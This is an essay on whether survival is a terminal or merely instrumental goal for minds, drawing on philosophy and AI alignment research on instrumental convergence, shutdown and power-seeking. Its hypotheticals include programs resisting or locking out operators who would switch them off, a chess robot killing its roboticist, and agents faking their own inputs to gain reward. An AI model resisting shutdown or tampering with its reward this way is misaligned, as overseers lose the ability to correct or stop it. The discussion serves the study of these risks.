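# Is continuing to live a special goal for a mind, or one goal among others?

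## What it would mean for survival to be a special goal

Self-preservation is the tendency of a living thing or a mind to act so that it goes on existing. Nearly all people want to go on living, and much of what they do each day serves that wish. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason requires this goal. Thomas Hobbes, in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), held that reason forbids a man to do what is "destructive of his life". Less than a century later, David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* listed "the love of life" beside kindness to children, among the instincts that people mistake for reason because they feel so calm. Hobbes's view implies that a person who does not care to live has made an error, while Hume's implies that the person is unusual, and perhaps unlucky, but need not be wrong about anything.

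In this debate, survival means that a mind continues to exist as the same mind. "Mind" covers people, animals, and the artificial and imaginary agents that philosophers use as test cases.

### Goals and value systems

A mind wants a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps bring about something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who wants to save his sister's life and wants to give her penicillin. English uses the same verb for both, but if the man came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would stop wanting to give it to her and still want to save her.

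The distinction resembles an older one between intrinsic and extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains it by asking why it is good to help people. One answer is that it meets their needs, but we can then ask why that is good, and so on until we reach something that "just is" good. Intrinsic value concerns what is good, though, while a terminal goal concerns what a mind wants. A mind could want something worthless for its own sake, so even if everyone wants to live for its own sake, that alone would not show that everyone should.

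A terminal goal also need not be the most important one. Yudkowsky supposes that curing the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The brother would then weep and withhold the penicillin. He would still want her to live as an end in itself, but his other terminal goals would outweigh that one. Similarly, a person who dies for a cause may have wanted to live for its own sake until the end. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with life and includes consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and many others. By contrast, a short forum post, *Rock bottom terminal value*, contends that life is worth wanting only for the happiness it allows.

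A utility function makes these ideas exact. It is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. In Yudkowsky's example the outcome "sister lives" gets 1 and "sister dies" gets 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes O, of the utility of O multiplied by the probability of O given A:

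EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving penicillin therefore scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 0.3. A value-optimising mind chooses the action it expects to serve its goals best, so here it gives the penicillin. Terminal goals appear in this formula as utilities. Instrumental goals have no utilities of their own and enter only through the probabilities, so they change whenever the mind's beliefs about cause and effect change. We can therefore ask of any mind whether its own survival affects the utilities or only the probabilities.

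A value system is the whole set of terminal goals that an individual or group holds, with the weight given to each. Human value systems probably do not fit a single simple utility function. In *Terminal Value*, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek list survival among human terminal values, along with health, curiosity and love, but note that these values often contradict one another and change over a lifetime. They also doubt that anyone knows whether human wants divide cleanly into terminal and instrumental ones.

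### Three minds

Three simple cases help to keep the possibilities apart.

The archivist program's only goal is that a certain library stay intact. Its utility function assigns 1 to every outcome in which the library is intact in a hundred years and 0 to every other outcome, whether or not the program is still running then. Suppose it estimates the library's chances at 0.95 if it keeps working and 0.80 if its operators switch it off. It will prefer to keep working. But if a better guardian could raise the chances to 0.99 by taking its place on the machine, the program will prefer to stop.

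Suppose that, for a parent, her own life adds 1 to the value of an outcome and her child's life adds 9. A truck is coming towards the child. If she pushes the child clear, she will die and the outcome is worth 9. If she does nothing, the child will die and the outcome is worth 1, so she pushes. But if she could shout a warning that would save the child 95 times in 100 at no risk to herself, the expected value would be 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55, and she would shout instead. Her wish to live is weaker than her wish for her child to live, but it is real, because without it she would push even when she could shout.

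Yudkowsky discusses a mother in the same position and a sceptic who insists that she must be acting for her own satisfaction. He answers with the formula above, which assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Everyone ranks the action they choose highest, so the fact that the mother does too doesn't show that she is seeking satisfaction. She is aiming for an outcome in which her son is alive and she is dead, and that outcome does not include her feeling satisfied.

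The last case is a mind that wants only its own survival. It assigns a value of 1 to every outcome in which it exists and 0 to all others. It may look after a library or a child if doing so helps it survive, but it would abandon either for the slightest improvement in its odds.

### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind clever enough to protect a library for a century, like the archivist program, need not come to care about itself. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final (that is, terminal) goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means. He allows some exceptions: a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

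Bostrom compares the thesis with Hume's theory that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts would not by itself give the archivist program a wish to live. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory, and it leaves open whether some goals are irrational. Bostrom uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but notes that the man could still be an excellent planner.

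Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the claim with a thought experiment about money. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem, so it should be able to solve the problem as well as people could. The same argument applies to libraries. Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, which says that such a mind is possible, from a strong form, which adds that it need not be twisted or inefficient.

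One objection comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which argues that perception, learning and reasoning all evolved, that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and that evolved intelligence therefore comes with values built in. This may well be true of organisms, but it does not seem to refute the weak form of the thesis, which requires only that one mind of a different sort be possible. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised a more difficult objection to the strong form in the comments below Arbital's article. He thought its supporters were far too confident and suggested that it might fail, for example, because systems that simply want to reproduce and extend their influence could have a fundamental advantage. The archivist program would then be possible, but at a disadvantage to such systems.

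If the thesis holds, a mind does not acquire a terminal wish to live just by becoming intelligent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more general point that training a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal. But the thesis is about which minds could exist and does not settle which ones do. Arbital also says explicitly that the thesis makes no claim about what anyone ought to want.

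### Five senses of "privileged"

A privileged goal is one with a standing that other goals lack. There are at least five things this could mean:

- *Universal*: every mind in fact has the goal.
- *Enabling*: a mind must achieve the goal in order to pursue any other.
- *Constitutive*: nothing counts as a mind with values unless it has the goal.
- *Normative*: a mind that lacks the goal is making a mistake.
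- *Overriding*: the goal outweighs every other when they conflict.

Survival can be enabling, in that a mind needs it to pursue its goals, without being a terminal goal. The archivist program must be running to repair a shelf or raise a fire alarm, but its utility function assigns no value to its own running. Yudkowsky notes that people easily confuse the two kinds of goal. They suppose that an agent that wanted only to spread its genes would starve unless it also wanted food for its own sake, though nobody needs a terminal goal of opening car doors to get into a car. Survival is also necessary only for pursuing the program's goal, since the library can stay whole after the program is gone.

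The goal of survival can also be universal without being normative. If a catastrophe killed every mind except those that wanted to live, all the remaining minds would share that goal. If someone then built a mind without it, the new mind would be unusual, but the catastrophe would not have given it a reason to want to live. If lacking the goal is a mistake, it was a mistake before the catastrophe too, and a separate argument is needed to show that.

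And survival can be terminal without being overriding, as it is for the parent.

The table sets out how each of the three minds stands to each sense, taking "the goal" to be survival as a terminal goal.

| Sense | Archivist program | Parent | Mind that wants only its own survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Lacks the goal, so it is an exception | Has the goal | Has the goal |
| Enabling | Holds | Holds | Holds, though it has nothing else to pursue |
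| Constitutive | An exception, if the program has values at all | Meets the condition | Meets the condition |
| Normative | Mistaken, if the claim is true | Not mistaken in this respect | Not mistaken in this respect |
| Overriding | Does not hold | Does not hold | Holds, for want of any rival |

The entries for the universal and constitutive claims need qualification. The universal claim is about minds that actually exist, so an imaginary program shows only that the goal *need not* be universal. Anyone who holds the constitutive claim will reply that the archivist program has no values and only behaves as if it did. Describing the program as "wanting" something assumes that this reply is wrong, so the example clarifies the disagreement but cannot settle it without further argument.

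### The two positions

People who think survival is special rarely rely on only one sense of the word. Hobbes's law of nature is normative, but he joined it to a claim about motivation. He held that every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it, so no one can really mean to give up the right to resist a killer. The parent is a hard case for that premise. The philosopher Bach Ho accepts that happiness, friendship and the appreciation of art are good for human beings, but argues that they are good only because, and only as far as, they help people survive, whereas survival is usually seen as a means to such goods. Ayn Rand, the novelist and philosopher whom Moen quotes in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, claimed that value itself depends on life, which is the constitutive sense. The forum post *There is only one goal or drive only self perpetuation* makes the strongest claim,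 that an organism that does not put survival above everything will die before it can achieve anything else. This moves rather quickly from the enabling sense to the overriding one. But the parent achieves what she most wants by dying, and the archivist program may do so by shutting down.

On the other side, survival is one goal among many. Hume held that a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief about what exists or leads someone to choose means that will not work. A person who makes neither error could prefer his own "total ruin" to a stranger's slight discomfort without being unreasonable. Bostrom observes that minds with human-like motives often place some final value on their own survival. He regards this as optional, though most minds would have reason to survive as a means to their other goals. People who take this side can accept that survival enables other goals,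 and even that every living human has it as a terminal goal. But they deny it follows that a mind that lacks this goal, or trades it away, has gone wrong.

Whether survival is a special goal affects how to assess the charge that a value system is "destructive". Suppose the archivist program deletes itself to make room for the better guardian. Its value system has failed by the standard of survival, because the program no longer exists, but has succeeded by its own standard, because the library is safer. If the mind that wants only its own survival deleted itself, its value system would fail by both standards. If survival is privileged in the normative sense, a critic can hold the program to a goal it does not have and say it went wrong. If survival is one goal among others, the critic has correctly described what happened to the program but still needs a reason to call it a fault.

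## Survival as a means to other goals

The archivist program would usually try to stop its operators from switching it off, but only for the library's sake. The artificial intelligence writers Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom predicted that nearly every intelligent mind would likewise usually try to survive for the sake of its other goals.

### Omohundro and Bostrom's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is self-protection. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he gave the example of a robot built to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess. Any action that lets this happen has very low utility by the robot's own values, so the robot will act to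 prevent it, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that very smart people still disputed the point, although his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends.

The example assumes that the robot is a value-optimising mind, and Omohundro gave a reason from economics to expect this. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel only to end up where he started, and anyone who noticed could keep charging him for the next move. A mind able to inspect and rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them. Omohundro thought that, in the limit, such a mind would behave as if it maximised expected utility. This requires its preferences to be consistent but doesn't restrict what they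 are, so even a mind that consistently preferred its own destruction would qualify.

Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some things raise the chance of achieving a final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, he argued, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For survival, the argument runs as follows:

1. A mind has a goal that concerns the future.
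2. In many scenarios, if the mind still exists later, it can then do things that make the goal likelier to come about.
3. So it has an instrumental reason to exist later.
4. It has this reason even if it places no value on its own survival.
5. The same reasoning applies to a great many different goals, so a great many different minds will probably try to survive.

Bostrom says only that such minds would care about their survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. The goal must also concern the future. A program whose only goal was to make the best chess move now would not need to be running in an hour to achieve it.

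He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Filing a tax return helps people achieve most of their other aims by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to do it. The archivist protects itself for a similar reason. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the point with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can dodge a truck without a survival instinct, as long as it recognizes that the coffee won't arrive if the truck flattens it. A more recent restatement, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), likewise lists self-preservation among the shared instrumental goals because achieving a goal usually takes a working system, not because life is desirable in itself.

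If the argument is sound, survival is a means to many goals without being a terminal goal. The argument doesn't show that a mind ought to survive, because an instrumental reason is only as good as the goal behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button is necessary and sufficient to start one. If he intends to press the button, his intentions are consistent with each other. He ought to intend it according to theories that base reasons on desires, but presumably ought not to according to theories that base reasons on what is valuable. Someone who holds a value-based theory can say the same about the madman's reason to stay alive until he reaches the button.

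### When the archivist protects itself

Suppose that the archivist estimates the library's chances of being intact in a hundred years as follows.

| What happens to the program | Chance that the library stays intact |
|---|---|
| It continues | 0.90 |
| It stops, and nothing takes its place | 0.60 |
| A better successor replaces it | 0.95 |
| It destroys itself to stop a fire | 0.99 |

Under the program's utility function, each of these chances is an expected utility, and the program picks the option with the highest one. If the operators want to switch it off without replacing it, it compares 0.90 with 0.60 and tries to keep running. If they offer a better successor, it compares 0.90 with 0.95 and lets itself be replaced. If a fire breaks out, it can leave the fire to the sprinklers, which keeps the library's chances at 0.90, or flood the machine room, which puts the fire out but wrecks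 the computer it runs on. It floods the room because that gives the library a better chance. The same reasoning leads it to resist the operators in the first case and to accept being replaced or destroyed in the other two.

The program also has only limited reason to resist. Its survival is worth 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 to it when the alternative is an unguarded library. Suppose it could try to lock the operators out, with probability p of success, and that the attempt would lower the library's chances by d whether or not it worked, because the operators also mend the roof. Giving in is worth 0.60, and resisting is worth 0.90p + 0.60(1 − p) − d, so the program resists only if 0.30p is greater than d. With an even chance of success, it would accept a loss to the library of up to just under 0.15. The degree in Bostrom's "to some degree" can therefore be large or small, depending on how much the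 mind's presence matters to its goal. If the operators were excellent librarians, the 0.60 might rise to 0.90, and the program would have no reason to resist.

Whether survival promotes a goal therefore depends on what would happen otherwise. If the archivist continues, the library's chances are better than if it stopped, but worse than if it handed over to the successor. The philosopher Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and he examines whether probabilistic accounts, among others, can meet that need.

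The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case like the successor, in which two AIs have the same goals and the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take charge. The wiki calls such cases "pathological cases", but the choice serves the AI's own goals. A footnote in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement says that a robot without a survival instinct might sacrifice itself for the coffee more readily than a human would.

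A terminal wish to live would change some of these choices but not others. If the archivist had a small one, worth 0.07 in every outcome where it is still running, continuing would be worth 0.97. It would still resist a plain shutdown, and it would still flood the machine room, which is worth 0.99. But it would now refuse the better successor, which is worth only 0.95. Because the archivist resists the operators with or without this wish, an observer would have to offer it a successor to learn whether it wanted to live for its own sake. A mind that wanted only its own survival would refuse the successor too, but it would leave the fire to the sprinklers instead of flooding the machine room.

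### What has to survive

When the successor takes over, the program ends, but the successor goes on looking after the library. Most of the archivist's purposes require only that some program with its goal keeps running, whether that is the original, a copy, or a different program with the same aim. Suppose an exact copy already runs on a second machine and one archivist can do all the work. The library's chances are then 0.90 whether or not the operators delete the original, so the original has no instrumental reason to object.

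Bostrom concluded that keeping one's final goals, which he calls goal-content integrity, is in a sense "even more fundamental than survival" as an instrumental motive. A mind is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion, and then works against everything it had wanted. If a library's chance of survival were 0.10 with a book-burning archivist and 0.60 with no archivist, an archivist that wanted to protect the library would rather cease to exist than acquire the goal of burning books.

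Bostrom thinks this seems strange because humans usually have survival among their final goals. A person who learned that he would wake up tomorrow with quite different values might well prefer that to not waking up. Software can be different, since programs can change bodies and duplicate themselves, and perhaps swap memories and rebuild their personalities. Bostrom imagines a population of such programs as a "functional soup" in which it would sometimes make more sense to count "teleological threads", telling processes apart by their final values instead of their bodies or memories. Counted this way, the archivist lives on in a successor with the same goal, though it would not on a more ordinary way of counting. The library's chances are 0.95 either way, so the program can leave open whether the successor is "really" itself, a kind of question that Derek Parfit asked about people.

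Goal preservation is not always the best policy either. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Totschnig, the case for fixed goals is that a mind that seeks only to maximise its utility function, and can foresee that an action would alter that function, will never choose that action. But both Bostrom and Omohundro list exceptions. A mind might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because they would not deal with it otherwise. It might come to value retaliation for its own sake, even at a loss to itself, as a deterrent, an example Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter. Except where the goal concerns the mind's own values, the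 mind has reason to make the change because the effects would serve its present goals, just as the archivist had reason to destroy itself to keep the library safe. Bostrom adds that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires a mind to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Instrumental convergence has to rest on means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold for minds with any ends. A mind is means-irrational if it has a goal and does not take the means the goal requires. Once it has dropped a goal, it can no longer be irrational in this way about that goal,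 so they argue that there is no moment at which dropping it is instrumentally irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and can be perfectly rational, but they argue that means-rationality does not require it.

When Southan presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic simplified an example from it. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half done. On the paper's view, Marian is never irrational, because she was painting on the first day and had no goal to fail on the second. The critic answers that she acts irrationally when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows there won't be one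 unless she presses it.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and called it the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure now that you will later lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception when the means you will lack is the goal itself, because then the failure comes only after the goal is gone. The critic replies that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, and Marian fails to take them while she still has the goal, so it does not matter when the wall turns out not to be blue.

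The critic seems to have the stronger argument, partly because the exception is hard to limit. Suppose the archivist lets its operators switch it off and the library burns down a year later. The archivist has no goals at the time of the fire, so it has not failed at any goal it has. By the same reasoning, self-preservation would not be instrumentally required either. Some people may welcome that result. But it would mean that a mind could wreck its own project today without making an instrumental mistake, as long as it made sure it would no longer exist, or no longer care, when the project failed.

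Other commenters traced the dispute to two ways of evaluating the future. Write V₀ for the values a mind has now, Vₜ for the values it will have at a later time t, and sₜ for the state of the world at t. A mind may try to maximise either of these sums:

Σ V₀(sₜ), which judges every future state by its present values;

Σ Vₜ(sₜ), which judges each future state by the values it will have at that time.

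A mind that uses V₀ will resist most changes to its goals. The archivist, for example, cares whether the library is intact in a hundred years, not whether it will still care about the library then. A mind that uses Vₜ has no reason to resist such changes, and one commenter observed that it would want to rewrite itself at once so that its goals were very easy to achieve. Southan disagreed, saying that the paper does not assume the mind is short-sighted or seeks satisfaction. He said the mind may look ahead using its present goal and still treat failure to achieve that goal as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has it. His critics found it hard to see how this differs from not using the present goal to judge that future.

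Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought the real disagreement was about what a goal is. A man who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, hardly has that goal. In Herd's view, a real goal includes mechanisms that steer decisions towards achieving it, and those mechanisms would block a decision to abandon it. Southan replied that this was the issue he needed to say more about. He granted that AIs might well have values of the V₀ kind, but objected that the instrumental convergence thesis was meant to cover any likely superintelligence, however alien, and so could not rest on the assumption that they would.

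So a value-optimising mind whose utility function is about outcomes in the world has a reason to preserve its goals despite the objection. But Southan and colleagues are right that having a goal is not enough for this, and that it also takes an assumption about how the mind judges its future. The instrumental reason to survive is conditional too. If the archivist lost interest in the library, however that happened, it would also lose that reason to keep running.

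### One goal and the whole set

The archivist's reasons are easy to identify because it has only one goal, but most minds we know have many. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reconstructs the verbal argument in three steps. First, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would raise its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself. Second, agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation. Third, they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

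Thorstad argues that the premise does not establish that agents will pursue self-preservation, because it concerns a single goal and an agent acts on all of its goals. Self-preservation might serve one goal and damage others, such as respect for human preferences. To support the claim, the premise would have to be that survival serves an agent's goals as a whole, and someone would have to specify how the agent balances those goals when they conflict. In another paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

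A second goal for the archivist makes the gap visible. Suppose it also wants, for its own sake, to comply with its operators' orders, and that an outcome in which it obeys an order to shut down is worth an extra w. Disobeying is worth 0.90 and obeying is worth 0.60 + w. Survival still raises the library's chances by 0.30, exactly as before. But if w is more than 0.30, the program shuts down. More generally, if the values of its goals simply add up, let wᵢ be the weight of goal i and Δᵢ the change that survival makes to the chance of achieving that goal. The mind has reason on balance to survive when

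Σ wᵢ × Δᵢ > 0

Bostrom's argument is a reason to think that Δᵢ is positive for many individual goals. Whether the sum is positive depends on which goals the mind has and how heavily it weights each one. For the parent with no time to shout, the sum is 1 − 9 = −8.

Some of the more alarming versions of the argument depend on leaving goals out of this sum. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot kills the roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The conclusion follows for that robot because chess is all it wants. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that such scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals, whereas agents with many values have to make trade-offs. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement does consider an AI with many strange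 goals. It argues that at least one of them would probably benefit from large-scale infrastructure, so the AI would probably want to build a lot of it. This again infers what an agent would want overall from what would serve one of its goals.

The step is sometimes sound, though. If survival helps with one goal and makes no difference to the rest, the mind has reason to survive. The step can fail only when another goal counts against survival, and a defender of Omohundro can say that a mind with odd goals that nobody chose carefully may well have no such goal. Omohundro's definition of a drive also allows for exceptions, since it covers only tendencies that nobody has counteracted. Thorstad can reply that a mind's other goals may counteract the tendency to survive, and that we can't know how often they will without assumptions about what those goals are and how much they weigh. Alexander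 Turner and colleagues, and Gallow in *Instrumental Convergence?*, have tried to replace such assumptions with mathematical results about goals chosen at random or goals in general.

A terminal wish to live is one more goal in the same sum, with its own weight and a Δ of 1, and other goals can outweigh it or make it unnecessary. Behaviour is weak evidence of what a mind wants because, if a mind resists shutdown, we may infer that the sum was positive, but not which terms made it so. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of AI models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation only "weakly plausible". The evidence came from narrow test settings and cannot yet separate instrumental self-preservation from an effect of the test scenario.

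## What formal models say about a mind's own end

We can seldom tell from behaviour alone which goal made a mind resist shutdown. But a mathematical model of an agent specifies its goals, so we can check whether optimising for them, by itself, adds a preference for staying alive.

### What death is worth

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives a percept from the environment, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. It always chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards.

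AIXI's probabilities for its next percept can add up to less than 1, for reasons to do with the limits of computation. Suppose it expects three possible percepts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as its estimate of the chance that it is about to die. A dead agent gets no more percepts, and since it needs a percept to choose its next action, it takes no more actions either. For a history h and an action a, the probability of death is

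L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every possible percept e.

An agent's death can be defined as the point where it stops receiving percepts, or as its entry into a state that it can never leave and where it gets the same reward at every step. For an agent that maximises reward, the two definitions are equivalent if the reward in the death state is 0, because a percept that never arrives and a reward of 0 both add nothing to the total. AIXI, which maximises reward, therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although nobody wrote that value into it.

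Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some action has a positive expected reward, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for the agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the usual range, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

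Shifting a utility scale up or down normally makes no difference to a decision, just as the warmer of two days is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it can change whether an agent prefers to go on living. If an agent can live for ten steps with a reward of 1 at each, or end now and get 0, it prefers to live, by 10 to 0. Subtracting 2 from the reward for every step it lives brings the ten-step total to −10, while ending now still gives 0, so the agent prefers to end now. Its ranking of ten-step lives stays the same, because each of them loses 20.

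| Option | Original total | 2 subtracted from each step lived | 2 subtracted from each of the ten steps, alive or dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 1 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Five steps at 1, then five at 0.5 | 7.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| End now | 0 | 0 | −20 |

Ending becomes the better choice because its value stays at 0 while the value of living falls below 0. If the subtraction also applies to the steps after death, as in the last column, living is again better by 10.

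Suppose a step of life is worth r to an agent and a step of being dead is worth d. The agent prefers to live if r is greater than d. Adding the same amount to both doesn't change this preference. Adding it to r alone can reverse the preference, yet it leaves the ranking of ten-step lives unchanged, so that ranking doesn't settle whether any of them is better than ending now. Someone also has to decide how a step of life compares with a step of being dead. Setting d at 0 is one such decision, and it is a value judgment, like judging some states to be worse than death. The decision also affects choices between longer and shorter lives. Ten steps at 1 total 10 and five steps at 1.5 total 7.5, so the longer life is better. If we subtract 1 from each step lived, the totals become 0 and 2.5, and the shorter life is better.

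The archivist program does not have this problem, because its utility function covers what happens after it has stopped. Subtracting 2 from every outcome lowers the value of continuing from 0.90 to −1.10 and the value of stopping with no replacement from 0.60 to −1.40, so the program still prefers to continue. The zero point matters for agents whose rewards stop when they do. For these agents, Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards in a sense sets the strength of the drive to survive.

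An agent's beliefs also affect how it treats danger. When AIXI does not know its environment, each risk it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe. Only its own death would favour the dangerous hypothesis over the safe one, and it can never observe that. In the long run, its estimate of the risk on the path it takes falls to zero, even if the true risk does not. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. But it can become careless about dangers it has survived many times, even if its rewards make death the worst outcome.

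### An agent that wants only to survive

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines a utility function for an agent that wants only its own survival. The agent's program is part of the environment, so outside events can alter it. The agent gets 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original, and 0 at every other step. An improvement to the code therefore scores 0, just as deletion does, so the agent would refuse even an upgrade that helped it plan.

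Ring and Orseau compared the survival-seeking agent with four agents that had other goals: reward, a goal that can be reached only once, correct predictions, and knowledge. They gave every agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it change its inputs before they reach its sensors. The box stands for any shortcut by which a clever agent might satisfy its utility function without doing what its designers intended.

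The reward-seeking agent sets the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 forever. After that, nothing in the world can raise its score, and only a change to its code can lower it. Ring and Orseau considered a special case in which the only program that could replace it is a "simpleton" that always receives 0. The agent then gets 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Survival is still only a means to reward for the reward-seeking agent, but in this setting the best way to act is the same for both agents. The result again depends on the zero point, because 0 is the lowest reward on the scale.

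The other three agents resemble the survival agent to different degrees:

- The goal-seeking agent can use the box to fake the observations that count as success. It may first look for somewhere safe to do so, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, or it may pursue the real goal if that is not too dangerous.
- The prediction-seeking agent can feed itself inputs that it is certain to predict. But while it does so it is blind to the outside world, so it cannot see a threat coming.
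- The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, which only returns what the agent put in. It must stay intact to go on learning, but staying intact is not enough to give it what it wants, so it never turns into a survival agent.

The survival agent is not always good at surviving. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action, then restores it. After a few such experiences, the agent never tries that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful for avoiding danger, the agent would not find out.

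Ring and Orseau offered most of these results as arguments, not full proofs. The results suggest that an optimising mind ends up only protecting itself when it can satisfy its goal from the inside and then just has to keep that arrangement going. A mind whose goal requires continued dealings with the world, such as the knowledge-seeker, still has other things to do besides protect itself.

### Survival under most goals

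A modeller can write down rewards that favour survival or rewards that favour death. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about which kind is more common. Suppose a mind will end up for good in one of four states, either shut down or in one of three rooms, and cares only about where it ends up. It first chooses whether to shut down or continue, and if it continues it picks a room. If each state is equally likely to be the one it values most, shutting down is best with probability 1/4 and continuing with probability 3/4. With nine rooms, continuing would be best with probability 9/10.

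The theorem does not require the four states to be equally likely. Any four different rewards, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and one of the three rooms gets it in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that more of these rearrangements favour it than oppose it, whichever rewards we started with. The proof shows that an action tends to be optimal if the options it leaves open include a copy, after relabelling the states, of every option left open by the alternative. After shutdown, a mind can only stay shut down, while a mind that avoids shutdown can choose any of the three rooms and stay there.

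"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It measures the power a mind has in a given state by averaging the best result the mind could get from there over many possible reward functions. This average leaves out the reward for the current state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for the shutdown state, because the mind can only stay there. It is 2/3 for a mind that can choose the better of two states and 3/4 for one that can choose the best of three. Survival counts as power-seeking in this sense because it leaves the mind more states to choose from.

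The theorem concerns how many goals favour survival, not how many minds have those goals. Turner and colleagues note that if an agent values only being shut down, the shutdown state gives it the most power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that engineers do not pick a rearrangement of rewards at random. For any reward function they would like an agent to have, there are many rearrangements they would not like. This is a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't show what engineers will choose.

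Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow the range of goals by taking training into account. They assume that training settles an agent's behaviour only in the states the agent visits, and that every reward function that fits the training is equally likely. They then put the agent in an unfamiliar state, where it can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for these two options produces another function that fits the training equally well. This new function doesn't favour shutdown, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. Adding more states that the agent can keep returning to lowers the odds of shutdown further.

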